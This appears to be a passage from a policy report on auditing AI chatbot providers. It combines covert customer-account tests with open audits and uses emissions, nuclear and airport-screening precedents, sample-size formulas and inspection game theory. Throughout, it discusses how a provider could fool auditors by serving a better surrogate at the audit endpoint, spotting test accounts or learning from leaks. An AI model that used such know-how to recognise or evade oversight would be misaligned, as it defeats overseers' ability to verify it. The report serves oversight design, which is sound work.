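The Commission's 2023 tests found no breaches in the standard laboratory and road tests and one failure in a durability test, according to the Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024). Some cars still had high emissions in particular conditions. One diesel, for example, emitted relatively high NOx at high altitude, where its software switched off part of the emission controls. National authorities had checked all of these exceptions and approved them in principle. The Commission, as the second tester, could therefore reveal the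 high emissions but could not treat them as a breach if the national authority had validly allowed them.

Carmakers also faced new tests and penalties, so the low number of breaches does not prove that separation worked. National reports on how the system is working might help to settle the question. Member states had until 1 September 2025 to submit them, but the journalist Peter Teffer counted only three after the Commission answered his request for documents (Teffer, 2026).

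### Unannounced visits are not covert tests

Nuclear inspectors combine announced and unannounced visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives notice of most routine inspections under its standard agreements with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, but it can make some at random without warning. The country approves the individual inspectors in advance, so the plant knows who they are when they arrive.

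Unannounced nuclear inspections work because the operator has little time to move or disguise material. An AI provider can reroute a query in a fraction of a second, so inspectors who visit its offices unannounced might find staff and records unprepared, but they would not see what customers get.

### Dividing the work in AI

Applying these cases to AI requires inference, because none of them involves a service that can give testers a different model from the one everyone else gets. The main difference between AI auditors is what they stand to lose if a provider discovers a covert test.

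| Auditor | Open access | What discovery puts at risk | Suitable covert role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes with agreements, such as AISI and CAISI | Unreleased models and versions without safeguards, if the provider agrees | Future access | Passing leads to a separate tester |
| Regulators with compulsory powers, such as the AI Office | Systems, records and sometimes weights, by order | The secrecy of later tests | Covert purchases by a separate unit |
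| Outside researchers and journalists | Usually little beyond public data | Their accounts, and possibly a lawsuit | Their own tests of the public service |

Institutes that rely on agreements with providers have the strongest reason to leave covert testing to someone else. Researchers and journalists are freer to test providers and publish their findings, but they have no right to use a cover identity. They may also have ties to providers, such as Common Sense Media's funding from the OpenAI Foundation.

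Under the vehicle regulation, surveillance authorities must take account of published results from recognised outside testers, but they can use only official tests to decide whether a car complies. The AI Office could likewise respond to a newspaper's findings by buying its own covert samples, without having to rely on those findings as legal proof.

The AI Office is the hardest case because it holds both open and covert powers. It can order access, so it depends less on goodwill than AISI or CAISI does. But companies can still come to recognise its staff, and an official who has spent months evaluating a company's model should not pose as one of its customers. Article 75a does not require the Office to separate open and covert work, but the Office could follow the vehicle regulation by putting them in different units with different managers.

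The article also affects who hears about a case. Before an inspection, the Office must inform the national authority where the company is based, and it must also send that authority copies of information requests, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It has no such duty for covert purchases, so one unit can keep their timing to itself. But if the Office appoints outside experts or auditors, it must share the information they obtain with the relevant national authorities. The article sets no deadline for this, so the Office could probably wait until the test was over. Using its own staff would be safer for a test that must stay secret for months.

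The Office could instead ask a national authority to run the covert tests on its behalf. That would put the two functions in different institutions without a new law, but more officials would know about the case.

### What the two sides may tell each other

Open auditors can tell covert testers which topics they suspect have problems, and give them version identifiers and release dates. The testers then know which version the open auditors examined and can look for evidence that customers are getting it. A list of known filters and regional rules would help the testers recognise differences that have innocent explanations.

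Open auditors may need permission to share even this much. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and a suspicion based on confidential documents could also be confidential. An institute should agree on what it can share before it signs. The AI Office has more freedom because Article 75a lets it use the information it collects for the purposes of the AI Act.

The provider can also recognise the covert test by its topics. If the open auditors have already asked about five topics, the provider can expect covert questions on the same five. A tester with 2,000 questions could spend half of them on those topics, or 200 each, and spread the rest across the other 195. The tester would still be almost certain to find a 5 per cent failure rate on a suspected topic, and would have some chance of finding a problem the open auditors had missed.

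Covert testers should keep their accounts, payment methods and schedules to themselves. The open auditors should not know about a test while it is running, so that they can't reveal it in a meeting with the provider. Afterwards, the testers can report results by topic and version, and add the exact questions when the provider has a right to see the evidence. They should also record what seems to have caused each failure, because the open auditors would need this to know what to investigate. TSA's inspectors had not recorded causes systematically, according to GAO's 2008 report.

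Someone has to compare the answers from the open and covert audits. A small third team could do this, and could also write a pool of questions and randomly send half to each institution. The provider then couldn't spot the covert questions by matching their wording to the open ones, and the two halves would differ in difficulty only by chance.

### How the barrier fails

On 28 April 2006, a TSA official emailed staff under the subject line "Notice of Possible Security Test", according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009). The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) later found that the message had compromised another government body's covert testing and that the official had not reported this. TSA (2007) had said that the sender did not know of any covert testing, that nobody meant to tip off the screeners, and that it recalled the message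 after 13 minutes.

Even if TSA was right about the intent, a warning can spread through people outside the test who do not know to keep quiet. Recalling the warning would not help against a dishonest AI provider, which could add the suspected accounts or topics to its routing rules within those 13 minutes and leave them there.

Shared contractors can also weaken the separation between the open and covert audits. A firm that grades answers for both may learn which accounts belong to the covert test, and it may want other work from the provider. The vehicle regulation's ban on reusing the original laboratory is a sensible precedent, but the pool of AI specialists is small, and several already work with OpenAI. A regulator could hire an ordinary market-research firm to hold the covert conversations, then give specialists the answers without the account details.

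A covert tester who leaves to work for a provider knows how the unit opens accounts and words its questions. If ten testers share 200 accounts, one departure exposes them all, whereas if each tester knows only their own 20, the unit can close those and keep the other 180. The unit also has to change how it writes questions, because a former tester could recognise the old style in accounts they never used.

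## Planning a programme that uses both kinds of access

An audit that mixes open and covert tests needs a schedule, whoever performs each part, because the provider learns something about the covert tests from every open step. Suppose a tenants' group complains that a chatbot often gets tenancy law wrong. The auditor wants to know whether the complaint is justified, what causes the errors, and whether the provider's eventual fix reaches customers.

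### The order of steps

The auditor begins with covert tests, before the provider knows about the audit. It uses ordinary accounts to ask roughly 290 questions on tenancy law and, as a control, 290 equally hard questions on consumer refunds. If lawyers mark 70 per cent of the tenancy answers and 80 per cent of the refund answers as correct, the complaint looks justified. The auditor also has a dated record of the answers customers were getting.

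Next it announces the audit and puts new questions of both kinds to the audit endpoint. With open access it can search much more widely by trying other areas of law and reading the provider's own test results. It can also look for the cause, for instance by running the model without its filters or checking whether tenancy questions go to a cheaper model. Meanwhile, it repeats the covert test from fresh accounts to compare the endpoint's answers with those given to customer accounts on the same days.

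The auditor then reports to the provider, waits for the fix and tests covertly a third time, again with new questions and accounts. If the tenancy score has risen to 80 per cent and the refund score has not changed, the fix has probably reached customers. If both scores have risen by ten points, a general update is the more likely cause.

The table shows how the first covert round changes the meaning of the later tenancy scores.

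| Covert, before the announcement | Covert, during the open audit | Audit endpoint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | The weakness is real and the provider is not hiding it |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | The endpoint differs from the service customers get |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | The service improved for customers after the announcement |

Without the first column, the chatbot in the last row would appear never to have had a problem. The two routes can differ for innocent reasons, so the middle row does not prove deceit. If the endpoint also scores ten points higher on refunds, the interface may be the cause, but a surrogate that is better at everything would produce the same pattern.

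### Starting openly instead

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues do the open step first, then check a sample of the endpoint's answers against the second source. This order does no harm in their model because they assume the provider cannot manipulate the second source. But a chatbot provider that has seen the open questions can manipulate that source by improving its tenancy answers for everyone or only for recently opened accounts.

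Starting with the open audit reveals the auditor's identity, the date and, with the first few questions, the topic. But the auditor learns how the system works before designing the covert test, and can warn the provider of a dangerous fault immediately. This order makes sense if the auditor has little reason to suspect deceit, or if only the provider can supply the model under test.

Starting with covert tests reveals nothing to the provider unless it recognises the auditor's accounts, in which case it sees some of the auditor's questions before the open audit begins. The covert round also takes time, during which customers keep getting bad answers. A two-week delay may be tolerable for tenancy advice, but if the covert round finds advice that could kill someone, the auditor should tell the provider at once, even though that means losing a clean comparison.

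### How many questions to ask

The figure of 290 comes from a standard formula for comparing two success rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. The number of questions needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 80 and 70 per cent, *n* is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. Smaller gaps require far more questions, and telling 80 per cent from 75 takes about 1,090 per group.

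The auditor needs about 540 questions in each of four groups to show that the gap between endpoint and customer scores is ten points wider on tenancy than on refunds. The sample must be this large because the comparison combines the chance variation of all four scores.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Asking 29 questions ten times each produces 290 answers but much less information than asking 290 different questions, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If the correlation between repeated answers is 0.5, the 290 answers provide about as much information as 53 independent ones (290 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

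### Screening 20 topics

Without the complaint, the auditor might have had to search 20 topics, comparing each with its own control questions, which would take 20 × 2 × 290 = 11,600 covert queries. Each comparison would also have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If no topic really differed from its controls and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

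Dividing the 5 per cent threshold by 20 brings the overall risk back to about 5 per cent. But this much stricter test requires about 553 questions per group for each topic, or 22,120 covert queries altogether.

An auditor can reduce covert testing by searching openly first and then checking the results covertly. In the open stage, the auditor compares all 20 topics through the endpoint and tolerates some false alarms. If this flags two topics, the auditor tests only those two from covert accounts, using new questions and dividing the 5 per cent significance level by two. Both stages must detect a weak topic, so two tests with 80 per cent power would catch it only 64 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore aim for 90 per cent power in each stage, which gives 81 per cent overall.

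| Plan | Open queries | Covert queries | Chance of catching a topic that is 10 points worse | Chance of any false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suspected topic, covertly | 0 | 580 | 80% | 5% |
| 20 topics covertly, no correction | 0 | 11,600 | 80% | 64% |
| 20 topics covertly, corrected | 0 | 22,120 | 80% | 5% |
| 20 topics openly, then two covertly | 15,560 | 1,840 | 81% | Below 5% |

The total number of queries falls by only about a fifth, but the number of covert queries falls by more than nine tenths. The second reduction matters more because each covert query needs realistic wording and a credible account, and adds to the risk that the provider will recognise the audit.

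The 81 per cent holds only if the provider serves its real model at the endpoint. If it serves a good surrogate instead, the open search will find no weak topics for the auditor to check. Three covert topics chosen at random would include a lone hidden weak topic only 15 per cent of the time. Complaints, leaked documents and journalists' tests are therefore valuable because they can point to a topic without relying on the endpoint.

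### What game theory says about secret timing

An auditor that cannot test everything may still deter cheating. Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War in models called inspection games. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analyses an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors under a nuclear test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes Dresher's game as one in which the other side can count the inspector's visits and choose when to break the rules.

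A two-month example shows how a provider can benefit from counting the auditor's tests. The auditor has one test, and the provider can cheat in one of the two months. The provider gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if it is caught. If the provider can see each test, the auditor's best plan is to test in the first month with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second.

- Cheating in the first month earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average.
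- Waiting also earns 1/3, because one time in three the test has already happened and the provider can cheat safely. Otherwise it behaves and earns nothing.

If the test is covert and equally likely to fall in each month, the provider's expected gain is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 whichever month it chooses. Hiding the test removes the entire expected gain because the provider never learns that the test is over.

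More generally, cheating does not pay if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule as *k* < *ρ*(*F* + *L*), where *k* is the cost of complying, *ρ* the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *L* any further loss. Take a provider that would save €2 million a year by answering legal questions with a cheaper model, and would lose €15 million if caught. If there is a 25 per cent chance of a covert test in any year, and a test exposes the cheating 80 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is

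0.25 × 0.80 × €15 million = €3 million,

so cheating does not pay. If the provider recognises 60 per cent of the tests and behaves well during them, the expected penalty drops to €1.2 million, and cheating pays again. The auditor would have to raise the chance of a test to about 42 per cent to restore the balance.

False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a provider that may be punished anyway gains less by being honest. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the extra expected penalty for cheating is 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.05) × €15 million, or about €2.8 million. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) applies similar reasoning to service providers that put up collateral. In that framework, rarer random audits require more collateral. This result assumes that providers choose how to behave before they know whether an audit is coming.

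### Why the auditor should announce the programme

Covert tests may catch a provider cheating even if no provider expects them, but they deter cheating only if providers know that such tests happen. The auditor should therefore announce that it runs covert tests and roughly how often, while keeping the dates, accounts and topics secret.

The announcement has to be binding, because an auditor that sees little cheating will be tempted to save money by not testing. Suppose a covert round costs €100,000 and exposing a cheat is worth €1 million to the auditor. With an 80 per cent detection rate, testing is worthwhile only if providers cheat at least 12.5 per cent of the time. Below that rate the auditor stops testing, and providers start cheating again. In equilibrium, providers cheat 12.5 per cent of the time and the auditor tests just often enough to cancel the gain from cheating, which is one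 year in six with a €15 million penalty.

Doubling the penalty would halve the amount of testing but leave the rate of cheating at 12.5 per cent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same effect in a game between an AI system and its auditor, and notes that the literature calls it the "paradox of penalties".

An auditor avoids this problem by committing to a testing rate in advance. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in *Inspection Games* (1995). In the games that von Stengel analyses, an inspector who commits to a random schedule gets full compliance for as long as there are inspections left. *Audit Games* (2013), which models a hospital checking who opens patients' records, also finds that the auditor does better by committing.

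An AI auditor could draw its test months at random each January, add a long random number to the list, and publish a digest of the two together. Without the random number, the provider could find the months by trying every combination. A year later, the auditor could reveal the list and the number to show that it had kept its commitment.

Committing to a level of inspection in advance can also reduce compliance. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that checks whether companies have removed people's data from trained models. In the model, the regulator always does better by its own measure if it announces how intensively it will inspect. But if it cares enough about fine revenue and low costs, it commits to fewer inspections and companies comply less. Although the paper calls this announcement policy "disclosed auditing", companies learn only the amount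 of inspection, so the result doesn't support revealing which accounts belong to the auditor. A legal minimum number of tests, like the one for cars, would help keep the regulator from announcing too few.

### When the answers do not match

If the endpoint does better than the covert accounts, the auditor should follow a procedure that it fixed before the test.

1. **Repeat the test.** The auditor uses new questions and accounts and queries both routes at the same time. Chance alone would make an honest provider fail two 5 per cent tests in a row only once in 400 times. The repeat should have about 480 questions per group, which gives it 95 per cent power, so that it rarely clears a provider that is cheating. The size of the gap should come from the repeat, because the first result attracted attention partly by being large.
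2. **Preserve the evidence.** The auditor adds each account's subscription and location to its record of the exchanges, and gives a digest of the file to a third party, so that nobody can accuse it of later changes. The people who mark the answers should not know which route each one came from.
3. **Ask for records.** The auditor requests the history of model versions, filters, routing rules and experiments for the whole period. Asking about particular accounts would identify them while the test may still need them.
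4. **Hear the provider.** The provider gets a deadline and enough of the questions and answers to reproduce the result. The auditor checks its explanation against the records and retires the accounts it has revealed.
5. **Publish.** The report gives the sample sizes, every comparison the auditor made, including those that found nothing, and the provider's reply.

The order changes if customers are in danger, in which case the auditor warns the provider before repeating anything.

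Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend separate verdicts on whether a system is unfair and whether its provider manipulated the audit, because the two call for different legal responses. Separate verdicts also make sense in the tenancy case, because the chatbot could be bad at tenancy law even if the provider presented it honestly, and it could be good enough for customers even if auditors received better answers. However, their protocol judges fairness from the endpoint's answers. If those answers fail the consistency test, the auditor has to judge quality from the answers collected covertly.

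For the second verdict, the auditor can report that customers got worse answers and that the provider's records did not explain the difference, but it should not allege cheating based on that difference alone.

### What the programme cannot reach

Covert tests cannot reach unreleased models, models that only the provider's staff use, or most restricted tiers. For an unreleased model, the auditor can prepare accounts in advance and begin a covert comparison on the day of release. A model that never leaves the company has no customer version to compare, so the auditor has to rely on open access and technical proof.

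Covert tests also become less effective with repetition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor that checks 8 of a company's 20 controls a year and notices a fault in a checked control 80 per cent of the time. Its chance of finding a given fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 per cent, in one year and 1 − 0.68³, or about 69 per cent, over three. The three-year figure assumes that the third audit works as well as the first. If the company learned to recognise the tests and the yearly chance halved each time, to 16 and then 8 per cent, the three-year figure would be only 47 per cent. A covert programme therefore has to budget for new questions, accounts and writers in every round.

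### Objections from providers

Providers can object that covert safety tests look like attacks. Their security staff may lose days investigating one, and a real attacker who gets caught could claim to be an auditor. Before testing starts, the auditor can leave a sealed list of its accounts with a court or notary, so that attackers using other accounts can't use this excuse. The auditor should also try to break into systems only by agreement with the provider, not as part of the covert tests. Security staff will still lose time to some false alarms.

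Covert queries cost the provider little to answer. The tenancy plan uses about 1,740 of them over three rounds, and the auditor pays for them like any other customer. Open access costs the provider more because its engineers have to build the endpoint and explain the system. If several authorities want the same access, the provider can fairly ask them to share one open audit.

Some providers will see a secret test as a breach of trust, particularly if they have already opened their offices to evaluators. Testing every provider secretly makes the test less of an accusation. Secret testing also benefits honest providers, because an open audit alone cannot show that their customers get the model the auditors saw.

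Announcing that covert tests will take place may push providers towards stricter identity checks for everyone, which would expose auditors and reduce ordinary customers' privacy. A regulator could require providers to justify new checks by citing a specific risk, but it may be difficult to tell a check meant to stop criminals from one meant to find auditors.
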